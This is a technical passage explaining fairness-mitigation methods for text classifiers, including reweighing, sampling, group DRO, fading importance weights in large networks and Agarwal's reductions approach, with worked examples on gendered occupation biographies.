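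An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A classifier has to separate surgeons from other people, using only the words "female" and "chief". Half the people are surgeons. Men are 85% of the surgeons and 50% of the others, and "female" appears in every woman's biography and in no man's. "Chief" appears in the biographies of 90% of male surgeons, 60% of female surgeons, 40% of other men and 10% of other women. A logistic regression fits these figures exactly, and gives the following probabilities that a person is a surgeon:

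| | Unweighted | Reweighed |
|---|---|---|
| Man, "chief" present | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Woman, "chief" present | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Man, "chief" absent | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Woman, "chief" absent | 0.12 | 0.31 |

Reweighing moves the coefficient on "female" from about −0.75 to +0.98. Before reweighing, the word lowers a person's score, mainly because few surgeons are women. Afterwards it raises the score, because "chief" is six times as common among female surgeons as among other women, but only 2.25 times as common among male surgeons as among other men. "Chief" is therefore stronger evidence of being a surgeon in a woman's biography than in a man's, and its absence is weaker evidence against her. In a swap test, the classifier would depend on "female" more than before, but in the opposite direction.

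The decisions do not change. With a threshold of 0.5, both classifiers label as surgeons only the people whose biographies contain "chief", and all of those people, so both identify 90% of the male surgeons and 60% of the female ones. Reweighing has made the average scores of women and men equal in the weighted data, but it has not equalised the true positive rates.

The coefficient of "chief", which is correlated with gender here, is 2.60 both before and after reweighing. Reweighing doesn't change the word's association with the label within each gender, so it doesn't reduce the classifier's dependence on the word.

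Deleting "female" from the text would not prevent the reversal, because the classifier would partly rely on weaker clues to gender instead. Suppose again that 10% of men and 2% of women mention football, regardless of their job or whether they mention being a chief. In the unweighted data without "female", "football" raises the log-odds of "surgeon" by between 0.09 and 0.27, depending on whether "chief" is present. In the reweighed data, it lowers them by between 0.14 and 0.36. "Football" alone has no association with the label in the reweighed data, but it still helps the classifier interpret "chief".

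These figures are only an illustration. If women and men with the same label used "chief" equally often, the coefficient on "female" would go to zero, and with other frequencies it could shrink or stay negative. A real biography also has many more words, whose effects may partly cancel. But the example shows that a classifier trained on balanced data can still depend on gender. Cheng and Mackey found that their weights barely changed social norm bias in word-list classifiers.

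### Oversampling, downsampling and balanced training

For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders change the number of examples instead. Their method, uniform sampling, draws examples at random from each combination of gender and label until it reaches the size it would have if gender and label were independent. In the example of nurses and surgeons, it draws about 697 male nurses from the 152 available, with many repeats, and keeps about 941 of the 1,486 female nurses.

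Preferential sampling aims for the same group sizes but chooses examples by how close they are to the decision boundary. If "surgeon" is the favoured label, it first trains a model to score how likely each person is to be a surgeon. It then duplicates the female surgeons with the lowest scores and removes the female nurses with the highest. Unlike reweighing, this changes which words are typical of female surgeons in the training data. If low-scoring female surgeons tend to write in a more feminine style, duplicating them should weaken the penalty on that style, although Kamiran and Calders did not test this on text.

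Oversampling on its own duplicates examples from the smaller group until it matches the larger one. Each of the 152 biographies of male nurses would appear nearly ten times, so the classifier could learn their accidental details as if they were typical of male nurses. Brandl and colleagues used this method on the language model RoBERTa, but it did not narrow the gender gap. Downsampling removes examples from the larger group. This avoids duplicates, but keeping equal numbers of women and men within each occupation would leave only 684 of the 2,918 nurses and surgeons.

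In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) compared weighting with downsampling on all 28 occupations. They used a fixed BERT model to turn each biography into a list of numbers, then trained a small neural network on those lists. They tried three kinds of balance. The first gives women and men equal weight overall. The second gives them equal weight within each occupation and, unlike Cheng and Mackey's variant, keeps each occupation's total weight unchanged. The third gives every combination of gender and occupation the same weight, so a rare occupation counts as much as a common one.

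Han and colleagues designed the second kind to promote equal opportunity. The usual training loss for a surgeon is −log p, where p is the predicted probability of "surgeon". Reducing the average loss over female surgeons tends to raise their true positive rate, and the same holds for men. When the two averages have equal weight, women as a group count as much as men in the loss, even though there are fewer of them. The true positive rates can still differ after training if surgeons of one gender are harder to recognise.

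| Balance | Method | Training biographies | Accuracy | RMS gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Equal overall | Weighting | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Equal overall | Downsampling | 237,000 | 82.1% | 15.9 |
| Equal within each occupation | Weighting | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| Equal within each occupation | Downsampling | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| All combinations equal | Weighting | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
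| All combinations equal | Downsampling | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |

Balancing women and men overall had almost no effect. The dataset already contains similar numbers of each, and this kind of balance leaves nearly all the nurses female. Balancing them within each occupation had a much larger effect. Downsampling beat weighting on both accuracy and fairness, even though it discarded about 86% of the data and both methods aimed for the same proportions. However, the researchers tuned the two methods separately and ended up with very different learning rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting. When every combination of gender and occupation was made the same size, downsampling left only 5,000 biographies and accuracy collapsed.

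A second experiment also suggests that balance does not remove every difference between groups. Han and colleagues trained classifiers to detect positive or negative sentiment in tweets written in African American or Standard American English. In the training data, 80% of the tweets in African American English were positive and 80% of those in Standard American English were negative. Weighting all combinations of dialect and sentiment equally reduced the gap between the groups from 31.0 points to 21.5. When the weights reversed the imbalance, to 40% and 60%, the gap fell further, to 11.3 points, and accuracy rose from 74.0% to 74.5%.

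They also built a network that took the person's group as input and had a separate component for each group. On biographies, this network had a gap of 19.2 points without balancing, worse than the standard classifier. After downsampling within occupations, its gap was 9.2 points, slightly better than the 9.7 points of the network that did not receive gender. Withholding gender from the classifier was therefore unnecessary once the data were balanced. Han and colleagues measured only accuracy and gaps, so their results do not show how much any of these classifiers depended on "she" or "mother".

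The same weights can make toxicity classifiers less likely to treat identity words as evidence of abuse. Here the group is defined by whether a comment contains a word such as "gay", not by the author's identity. In an invented example, 60 of 100 comments with the word are toxic, compared with 90 of 900 without it. The weight formula can also be written as P(y) / P(y | a), so the toxic comments with the word get a weight of 0.15/0.60 = 0.25 and the non-toxic ones get 0.85/0.40, or about 2.1. After weighting, toxic comments make up 15% of each group.

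Defining the group by the word itself targets that word more directly than reweighing by gender targets "she", and it needs no information about authors. But as with reweighing by gender, the coefficient on "gay" can still differ from zero if other words signal toxicity more strongly in comments that contain "gay". The method doesn't directly correct for words that are not on the list, such as slang for the same group.

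### Group distributionally robust optimisation

The weights so far depend only on how many examples each group has. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts them during training according to how badly the classifier is doing. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define a group for each combination of a label and an attribute that might mislead the classifier. If L_g is the average loss in group g, ordinary training minimises the average over all examples, whereas group DRO looks for the parameters θ that achieve

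min over θ of [max over g of L_g(θ)]

Nurses and surgeons, each split by gender, make four groups. Suppose the losses are 0.1 for female nurses, 0.2 for male surgeons, 0.6 for male nurses and 0.9 for female surgeons. Only the highest loss counts, so training concentrates on female surgeons. Once their loss falls below 0.6, male nurses become the worst group and training shifts to them. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and adjusts it gradually. The classifier needs group labels during training but not when it makes predictions.

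A classifier that relies heavily on "she" will do badly on male nurses and female surgeons, so group DRO penalizes that reliance, but it doesn't rule out using the word. As with reweighing, a classifier may achieve the lowest possible worst-group loss by treating the same words differently in women's and men's biographies.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on a text task that resembles occupation prediction. BERT classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, negation words such as "never" and "nobody" are strongly associated with contradiction, much as "she" is with nursing. The researchers divided 206,175 examples into six groups by label and by whether a negation word was present. The smallest group had 1,521 examples, which contained a negation word but were not labeled as contradictions.

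Group DRO had little effect when BERT was trained until it fitted the training data almost perfectly. Accuracy in the worst group was 66.4% on new examples, compared with 65.7% for ordinary training. When training stopped early, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy was only slightly lower, at 81.4% compared with 82.8%. These figures measure errors, not the weight that BERT gave to "never", but the gain came from the examples where relying on such words fails.

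Good results on training examples carry over to new examples less well for small groups than for large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the researcher chooses. This adds about 0.073C for 190 female surgeons and about 0.026C for 1,486 female nurses, so training gives the smaller group extra priority.

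Other methods set a separate weight for each example. *IFFair* (2025) estimates how removing a training example would change the classifier's losses on each group, and uses these estimates to choose the weights. Two examples about female surgeons, which reweighing would always weight equally, could then get different weights.

### Why weights can fade in large networks

Early stopping mattered for group DRO because a large network can often classify every training example correctly. A small model has to make some mistakes, and the example weights determine which ones are penalized most. A network that makes no mistakes on the training data has no such trade-off.

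The loss never quite reaches zero, however, so training continues to push the scores further from the boundary. Let m be the margin, the amount by which an example's score lies on the correct side. For large m, the usual loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by log w. For a male nurse with a weight of 4.59, the reduction is about 1.5, which is large when margins are around 2 but negligible when they are around 100. As the margins grow, the boundary depends more on where the nearest examples lie and less on their weights. Duplicating an example does not change its position, so the effect of oversampling should fade in the same way. Removing examples can change which ones are nearest, so downsampling can have a lasting effect.

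Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, with weights that made one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images that a network labelled "dog" had no clear relation to them. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of the test images, on average, and networks that differed only in their random starting values agreed on 78%. Downsampling one class did change the final predictions.

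Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when BERT judged whether two sentences had the same meaning. But the effect of the more extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, and people usually train BERT for three or four, so weights can still affect a language model trained in the usual way. They weighted whole classes, not combinations of gender and occupation, but the argument about margins applies to both. Xu, Ye and Ruan later explained the effect formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021).

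An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' influence because it stops the margins from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore it. The effect of a weight of 4.59 therefore depends partly on the strength of a penalty that has nothing to do with fairness. The word-list and embedding classifiers that Cheng and Mackey trained on biographies had an L2 penalty, so weights should keep their effect there.

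The L2 penalty may have to be much stronger than usual. On photographs, Sagawa and colleagues raised it from its default of 0.0001 to 0.1 or 1, and group DRO then increased worst-group accuracy on one dataset from 37.8% to 86.7%. A stronger penalty did not help BERT. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that, on images, L2 penalties tuned in the normal way changed fairness measures by less than 0.5% in most cases. These results suggest that the usual amount of L2 will not make a weighting method effective in a large network.

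Before their effect fades, the weights can help a network learn rare classes at about the same pace as common ones. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the others. Without weights, the network learned to separate the two common digits by step 40 but took until step 183 to separate the two rare ones. With weights, it improved on all four at a similar pace and had learned them by step 70.

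They explain this with a simplified model in which the time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly it shows up in the labels. A distinction between common classes is stronger than one between rare classes by the square root of the imbalance, so with ten times as many examples, the network learns it about 3.2 times as fast. Suitable weights on the training examples make the speeds equal. In this model, weighted and unweighted training reach the same solution, and the weights change only how training reaches it.

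*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier evidence that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones, and describes a remedy that changes the form of the loss instead of multiplying it by a weight. The paper itself studies retraining only a network's last layer, with fewer parameters than examples, a setting where ordinary weights still work. Han and colleagues used a similar setting, training a small network on fixed BERT representations, and weighting clearly changed their results.

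For someone who fine-tunes a whole language model on biographies, the choice of when to stop training is therefore part of the fairness method. If example weights reduce the model's use of "she" early in training, that reduction may disappear as the model comes to fit every biography, even though the example weights stay the same. Measuring the model's dependence on gendered words after three passes through the data would not show what it will be after a hundred.

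## The reductions approach: fairness constraints as a series of weighted training problems

Reweighing sets the weights once, before training, and doesn't check whether the trained classifier's predictions are equal across groups. The reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues instead trains a classifier, measures how much its predictions violate a chosen fairness condition, changes the weights and trains again.

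In computer science, a reduction solves a new problem by turning it into one that existing methods can handle. Here the new problem is to find the most accurate classifier that satisfies a fairness condition, and the existing method is any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples. Training uses each person's gender, but the finished classifier is group-blind, meaning it doesn't need that information.

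### Fairness as a list of inequalities

Let h(X) be the prediction for biography X, with 1 for "surgeon" and 0 for "not surgeon". The share of women whom the classifier labels as surgeons is then the average of h(X) over women, written μ_woman, and the average over everyone is μ_all. Agarwal and colleagues write demographic parity as two inequalities for each gender. For women, they are

μ_woman − μ_all ≤ 0 and μ_all − μ_woman ≤ 0

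In the earlier example with 400 biographies, the classifier labelled 16% of women, 45% of men and 30.5% of everyone as surgeons, so each group is 14.5 percentage points from the overall rate. Replacing the zeros with a small tolerance c allows each group's rate to differ from the overall rate by up to c. Fairlearn's *Reductions*, a guide to a widely used Python package, points out that the gap between two groups can therefore be as large as 2c.

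Equalized odds applies the same inequalities twice, once among surgeons and once among everyone else, which makes eight for two genders. All such lists of inequalities have the form Mμ(h) ≤ c, where μ(h) is the list of averages and each entry of M is 1, −1 or 0. Which people are included in each average must not depend on the classifier's decisions. This rules out predictive parity, which compares the fraction of women labelled as surgeons who really are surgeons with the same fraction for men.

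The algorithm searches among randomised classifiers. A randomised classifier Q contains several ordinary classifiers and draws one, with fixed probabilities, each time it makes a prediction. Its error rate and group rates are averages of its members' rates, weighted by those probabilities, so the problem is linear in the probabilities and much easier to solve.

### A price for each violation

The next step combines error and unfairness in one formula, the Lagrangian:

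L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ λ_k [γ_k(Q) − c_k]

Here err(Q) is the error rate, γ_k(Q) is the left side of the kth inequality, and λ_k is a nonnegative multiplier that penalizes violations of that inequality. Agarwal and colleagues treat the problem as a game between two procedures. The learner chooses a classifier that makes L small, and the other procedure chooses multipliers that make L large, with their total limited to B. When a classifier violates a constraint, the second procedure raises the corresponding multiplier, and the learner can then lower L by reducing the violation. At equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its choice alone. If B is large enough, the learner's mixture then has the lowest error possible under the constraints.

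The price-setter keeps a running score θ_k for each constraint, starting at zero. After the learner produces classifier h_t, the scores and prices become

θ_k ← θ_k + η [γ_k(h_t) − c_k]

λ_k = B e^(θ_k) / (1 + Σ e^(θ_j))

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. In this exponentiated-gradient update, adding to a score scales the corresponding Lagrange multiplier, and the formula then rescales all the multipliers to stay within the limit.

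The learner receives the prices as costs on individual predictions. For demographic parity, the costs for a person of gender a are

C⁰ = 1 for a surgeon, 0 for anyone else

C¹ = (0 for a surgeon, 1 for anyone else) + λ_a / p_a − Σ λ

C⁰ is the cost of predicting "not surgeon" and C¹ the cost of predicting "surgeon". For each group a, λ_a is the Lagrange multiplier on the group's rate being too high minus the multiplier on its being too low, and p_a is the group's share of the data. The sum is over the λ_a of all groups. The formula divides by p_a because one person changes the rate of a small group more than that of a large one.

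The reduction converts each example's two costs, C⁰ and C¹, into the label and weight that an ordinary learning algorithm takes as input. The label is the prediction with the lower cost, and the weight is the difference between the costs, |C⁰ − C¹|. When all the Lagrange multipliers are zero, every example keeps its true label and has a weight of 1.

### Two rounds by hand

This invented dataset has ten women and ten men. The classifier sees only whether a biography contains the words "surgical" and "community".

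| Words present | Female surgeons | Other women | Male surgeons | Other men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "surgical" only | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| "community" only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

For each combination of words, the learner chooses the label with the greater total weight. Let the constraint be demographic parity with no tolerance, and both η and B be 2.

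In round 1, all the scores are zero, so the two penalties for each gender cancel and the learner trains on the original data. Five of the six biographies with only "surgical" are of surgeons, so the classifier labels all six "surgeon". Only three of the eight with both words are of surgeons, so it labels those eight "not surgeon", along with everything else. It makes four mistakes (an error rate of 20%) and labels 50% of the men and 10% of the women as surgeons. Each gender's rate is 20 percentage points from the overall rate of 30%.

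The scores for "men too high" and "women too low" rise to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the other two fall to −0.4. The multipliers become 0.56 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second, so the net multiplier is 0.31 for men and −0.31 for women. Each gender is half of the data, so labelling a man as a surgeon now adds 0.31/0.5 = 0.62 to the loss for that example, and labelling a woman as one subtracts 0.62.

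| | Cost of "not surgeon" | Cost of "surgeon" | Training label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeon | 1 | −0.62 | surgeon | 1.62 |
| Other woman | 0 | 0.38 | not surgeon | 0.38 |
| Male surgeon | 1 | 0.62 | surgeon | 0.38 |
| Other man | 0 | 1.62 | not surgeon | 1.62 |

In round 2, the three surgeons whose biographies contain both words have a total weight of 3.6, while the five other women have a total of 1.9. The classifier labels everyone with "surgical" as a surgeon, which includes 60% of the men and 80% of the women, and its error rate is 30%. The women's rate is now too high, so the algorithm lowers the penalty on men, and round 3 produces the first classifier again.

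In later rounds, the second classifier appears about twice as often as the first. A mixture that uses the first a third of the time and the second two thirds of the time labels 56.7% of each gender as surgeons, with an error rate of 26.7%. The best single rule that uses these two words and exactly satisfies demographic parity labels nobody as a surgeon, with an error rate of 40%.

If the extra charge exceeded 1, the procedure would also change labels, which reweighing never does. At 1.3, labelling a woman who is not a surgeon as one would carry a net charge of −0.3, compared with 0 for labelling her correctly, so she would enter training as a "surgeon" with a weight of 0.3. Male surgeons would enter as "not surgeon" with the same weight.

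After each round, the algorithm averages all the classifiers and all the Lagrange multipliers so far and calculates how much each player could gain by switching to its best response. It stops when the larger gain is at most a chosen threshold ν. After two rounds, the mixture gives the two classifiers equal weight, with an error rate of 25% and a violation of 5 percentage points, and L is 0.265. Putting the whole multiplier limit of 2 on one violated constraint would raise L to 0.25 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.35, a gain of 0.085, so with a threshold of 0.01 the algorithm continues. With a learning rate this large, it would never stop, because the multipliers would keep swinging and the larger gain would settle at about 0.03.

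### Costs for equalized odds

For equalized odds, the adjustment to the cost of "surgeon" also depends on the person's true label y:

C¹ = (0 for a surgeon, 1 for anyone else) + λ_(a,y) / p_(a,y) − Σ λ_(a,y) / p_y

Here p_(a,y) is the share of all examples with that gender and label, p_y is the share with that label, and the sum runs over genders. In the dataset above, female surgeons are 15% of the examples and male surgeons 25%. Net Lagrange multipliers of −0.1 for female surgeons and 0.1 for male surgeons would change the cost of predicting "surgeon" by −0.67 and 0.4, giving weights of 1.67 and 0.6. People who are not surgeons have separate multipliers, based on the false positive rates.

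### A mixture has no single coefficient for a word

The algorithm outputs the whole mixture of classifiers. In linear form, the first classifier in the example could predict "surgeon" when −1 + 2 × surgical − 2 × community is above zero, and the second could do so when −1 + 2 × surgical is above zero. The word "community" appears in eight of the women's biographies and two of the men's, and its coefficient is −2 in the first classifier and 0 in the second. With other data, the constraint could increase the weight on a gendered word.

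Averaging the coefficients would give a different classifier. With a coefficient of −0.67 for "community", the averaged rule always predicts "surgeon" for a biography with both "surgical" and "community", whereas the mixture does so only two thirds of the time. Changing the word and comparing the mixture's probabilities is a better way to measure dependence. Adding "community" to a biography with "surgical" lowers the probability of the label "surgeon" from 1 to 0.67. The mixture can produce only a few distinct probabilities, so many biographies tie, which makes rank-based measures such as r_c less informative.

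The randomness also affects the people whose biographies are classified. Fairlearn randomly draws a classifier for each biography, so two identical biographies can get different labels, and so can the same biography on two occasions. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but the choice of classifier is still arbitrary. *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (2019) shows how to shrink such a mixture of classifiers to at most two when the constraint concerns false positive rates.

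### Grid search, and reweighing as one point on the grid

Grid search produces a single, deterministic classifier without solving the game. It tries a range of fixed Lagrange multipliers, which set the weight on each fairness constraint, trains one classifier for each setting, and keeps the one with the best balance of error and fairness. With two genders, demographic parity needs only one multiplier, because the adjustments for women and men, weighted by group size, must sum to zero. Equalized odds needs two, one for surgeons and one for everyone else.

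In the example, an extra penalty on men between 0 and 1/3 gives the first classifier, and a penalty between 1/3 and 1 gives the second. A penalty above 1 gives a third classifier, which labels people as surgeons only if their biographies contain both words. It labels 10% of the men and 70% of the women as surgeons. None of the three satisfies demographic parity. By default, Fairlearn trains ten classifiers and chooses among them by weighting error and constraint violation equally. This weighting would rate the first two classifiers equally, since one has an error of 0.2 and a violation of 0.2, and the other has an error of 0.3 and a violation of 0.1.

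Agarwal and colleagues note that grid search can reproduce the weights used in reweighing, but only in the version for equalized odds, even though Kamiran and Calders designed reweighing for demographic parity. In the small dataset, reweighing gives female surgeons a weight of 1.33 and other women 0.86, which correspond to adjustments of −0.33 and −0.14. It gives male surgeons 0.8 and other men 1.2, which both correspond to an adjustment of 0.2. The demographic-parity version allows only one adjustment per gender, so it cannot reproduce the two different adjustments for women.

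Reweighing is therefore one point on a grid, chosen before seeing any predictions. In the example, that point is too close to the starting point to change the classifier. Among biographies with both words, the surgeons' total weight is 3.5 and the others' is 4.3, so the learner produces the first classifier again, with its 40-point gap.

### What the algorithm guarantees

The first guarantee concerns training time. If K is the number of inequalities and ρ is the largest amount by which any classifier can break one, the algorithm reaches the threshold ν with a suitable learning rate within

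4ρ²B² log(K + 1) / ν²

rounds. The number of constraints matters little because it appears inside a logarithm, but halving ν quadruples the limit.

The second guarantee compares the resulting mixture Q̂ with Q*, the most accurate randomised classifier that satisfies the constraints on the whole population. With high probability,

err(Q̂) ≤ err(Q*) + 2ν + (a term that shrinks like n^(−α))

γ_k(Q̂) ≤ c_k + (1 + 2ν)/B + (terms that shrink like n_j^(−α))

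The first line means that the mixture is nearly as accurate as the best fair mixture, and the second means that it nearly satisfies every constraint. Here n is the number of training examples, n_j is the number of people in a particular average, and α is 1/2 for most families of classifiers. For equalized odds, one such group is female surgeons, so adding biographies of male professors would not reduce the term for that group.

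The limit B matters because the bound on the violation includes the term (1 + 2ν)/B. With B = 2, as in the worked example, the bound allows a violation of about 50 points. Reducing that term to about one point requires B = 100, and with ν = 0.01 and two genders, the upper limit in the first guarantee is then 2.6 billion rounds. Actual runs are far shorter. In a demonstration notebook for the AIF360 toolkit, *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn.ipynb*, the algorithm trained the base classifier 29 times.

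Both guarantees also assume that in every round the learner finds the classifier with the lowest weighted number of mistakes. Logistic regression minimises a smoother loss instead, so the guarantees are only approximate for the word-list classifiers in this field.

### The original experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested the approach on four tables of personal data.

| Dataset | People | Prediction | Protected attribute |
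|---|---|---|---|
| US census income | 48,842 | Earns over $50,000 a year | Gender |
| COMPAS criminal records | 7,918 | Reoffends | Race |
| US law students | 20,649 | Passes the bar exam | Race |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Has a prestigious occupation | Gender |

They also ran the income task with four groups defined by gender and race. They trained logistic regressions and boosted decision trees on 75% of each dataset, with tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1, and tested them on the rest. They compared the results with ordinary training, reweighing, Hardt and colleagues' post-processing, and a method by Kamiran and Calders that changes the labels of people near the decision boundary.

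Most methods greatly reduced the disparities with little loss of accuracy, although error rose more on the Dutch data. The reductions approach matched or beat every alternative, within statistical uncertainty. No other method was both fairer and more accurate than reweighing, but reweighing often left a substantial disparity. Relabelling was often less fair and less accurate than another method. Post-processing left no detectable disparity, but sometimes made more errors than the reductions approach at a similar level of fairness.

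Grid search sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data, but it did almost as well as the full algorithm on new data. It was not feasible with four groups because it would have to search over three numbers for demographic parity and six for equalized odds. Trying ten values for each number would mean training a thousand classifiers for demographic parity and a million for equalized odds.

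These results only partly apply to biographies. The researchers gave every classifier the protected attribute as an input to keep the comparison with post-processing fair, so the reductions approach could adjust for gender directly. A text classifier that isn't given gender can adjust only through the words, which may reduce accuracy more. The researchers also measured only errors and group rates, not how much the classifiers relied on particular inputs.

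### Running it on text

Researchers still use the algorithm, for example in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), which concerns patients taking medication for opioid addiction. The main implementation is Fairlearn, whose version 0.14.0 came out on 7 June 2026, according to piwheels' *fairlearn*. It works with any base learner that accepts example weights and runs for at most 50 rounds by default. After each round, it solves a small linear program to find the best mixture of the classifiers trained so far. In the worked example, this step would find the one-third and two-thirds mixture after two rounds.

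The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* lists repeated retraining and slow convergence among the method's drawbacks. Training fifty logistic regressions on word lists is practical, but fine-tuning fifty language models is much less so. Prediction also requires every model that has a positive probability in the mixture. *FIFA* (2022) recommends grid search for larger models because only one model has to be kept.

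Occupation prediction adds a second difficulty, since the original algorithm handles only two classes. A researcher could train a separate fair classifier for each of the 28 occupations, which would take up to 1,400 training runs. But to predict one occupation per person, the system would then have to combine the 28 outputs, and the combined prediction could be unfair even if each classifier is fair.

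*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the algorithm to many classes. Each example gets a separate weight for every class, and the class with the highest positive weight becomes its training label. For 28 occupations and two genders, the paper's version of equalized odds would have 3,136 inequalities, because it covers every pairing of predicted and true occupation. Because of the logarithm, these would add only modestly to training time, but many of the averages would cover very few people. The researchers tested the method on ten tables with at most six classes and report fairness improvements of up to 92%.

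The reductions approach can also impose demographic parity and equalized odds together. If the share of surgeons differs between women and men, both conditions hold exactly only when the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, and then the prediction doesn't help identify surgeons. Combining the two therefore makes sense only if some violation of the constraints is allowed.

A classifier that uses tens of thousands of words as features may label every training biography correctly. Its true positive rates are then 100% for both genders and its false positive rates are zero, so equalized odds holds on the training data. The Lagrange multipliers therefore never shift the training weights toward either gender, and the algorithm returns the ordinary classifier, even if its error rates differ between genders on new biographies. A strong L2 penalty or a smaller vocabulary would leave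 some training errors for the constraint to act on.

Rare occupations also make the weights volatile. Suppose female surgeons are 0.5% of the examples and have a net Lagrange multiplier of −0.01, balanced by 0.01 for male surgeons. This changes the female surgeons' penalty by 0.01/0.005 = 2 and triples their weight. A few unusual biographies could then have a large effect on the words the classifier learns.

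### Extensions to neural networks

Neural networks can serve as the base learner, but the results are mixed. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, applied Fairlearn's algorithm to four kinds of model on two medical datasets and COMPAS, with equalized odds across racial groups as the constraint. Disparities fell in most cases. On the smallest dataset, however, the share of children's urinary tract infections that a neural network detected fell from 53% to 1%. Its error rates were nearly equal across groups because it missed almost every infection in all of them.

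They also ranked each model's inputs by average SHAP attribution before and after applying the constraint. For logistic regression, the correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.95 on every dataset. For the neural network, it was 0.61 on the infection data, 0.67 on COMPAS and 0.91 on the largest dataset. Enforcing fairness can therefore change which inputs a network relies on, though these datasets were tables with at most 210 inputs and no text.

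A further concern is that the effect of example weights fades in large networks, since the reductions approach also relies on weights. The effect of the labels it changes should last longer, because a network that fits every training example will also fit the changed labels.

Maheshwari and Perrot (2022), in *FairGrad*, avoid repeated training by updating the group weights after every batch as a single network trains. The method handles many classes and adds little to the training time, even for BERT. It also allows negative weights, which push the network towards getting an example wrong, much as changing a label does. They prove that some problems have no fair solution without negative weights. They compared FairGrad with Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm and other methods on 200,000 tweets and several other datasets, and no method was consistently best. FairGrad was generally among the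 fairest, with a slight loss of accuracy. Maheshwari and Perrot recommend large batches because small ones give unreliable estimates of each group's error rate.

In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) found no standard method for constrained training of deep networks in general, and no algorithm with guarantees for the full problem. The software is still developing, and *humancompatible.train* (2025) adds several algorithms for constrained training to PyTorch.

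Kliachkin and colleagues constrain the difference in average loss between groups, not the difference in prediction rates. A rate changes only when a score crosses the threshold, so its gradient is usually zero and gradient-based training can't use it. But equal losses don't imply equal rates. Suppose a network gives two female surgeons probabilities of 0.6 each of being surgeons, and two male surgeons probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. The average loss is 0.51 for both groups, yet at a threshold of 0.5 the network classifies both women as surgeons and only one of the men.

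## How a fairness constraint can make a classifier use gendered words more

A group-blind classifier does not receive a person's gender when it makes a prediction, so it cannot apply different standards to women and men. If a constraint requires it to label more women as surgeons, training has to make it more likely to give that label to biographies that look like women's. Gendered words distinguish those biographies from men's, so a constraint that makes group results more equal can increase the classifier's dependence on these words.

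### A threshold that follows inferred gender

The costs in the reductions approach show how this happens. A wrong label costs 1, and labelling someone "surgeon" also adds an adjustment d_A that depends on the person's gender, A. The classifier receives only the words x, so the best label is the one with the lower average cost over everyone whose biography contains those words. For "not surgeon", the average cost is P(y = 1 | x), the share of those people who are surgeons. For "surgeon", it is 1 − P(y = 1 | x) + E[d_A | x], where the last term is their average adjustment. "Surgeon" is at least as cheap when

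P(y = 1 | x) ≥ 1/2 + E[d_A | x] / 2

The average adjustment depends on how likely the words are to come from a woman's biography, so inferred gender affects the decision even though the classifier does not receive anyone's gender as input.

When the data contain equal numbers of women and men, the two adjustments under Agarwal and colleagues' demographic-parity constraint are equal and opposite. Suppose they are −0.3 for women and +0.3 for men, and let q be the probability that a biography is a woman's. The threshold is then 0.65 − 0.3q.

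| Probability that the biography is a woman's | Average adjustment | Threshold for "surgeon" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.24 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20% | +0.18 | 0.59 |

Suppose two women each have a 45% probability of being surgeons, given their biographies. The classifier labels one a surgeon because her writing makes q 90%, but not the other, whose writing makes q 20%. A third woman has a 55% probability and a q of 20%. She would have passed the ordinary threshold of 50%, but the constraint removes her from the search results. A man with a 45% probability and a q of 90% now appears in them.

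Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, proved a general version of this rule in which false positives and false negatives can be weighted differently. They point out that a developer can build such a classifier from two ordinary models, one that predicts the label and one that predicts the group, and can change the strength of the adjustment without retraining either. If gender is an input, q is always 0 or 1, and the rule reduces to two fixed thresholds, here 0.35 for women and 0.65 for men.

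A system could instead guess each person's gender and apply the correction for that gender. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) reports that this generally fails to achieve demographic parity when the task is to predict a number. When the system guesses wrong, the person gets the other group's correction, so part of the gap between the groups remains.

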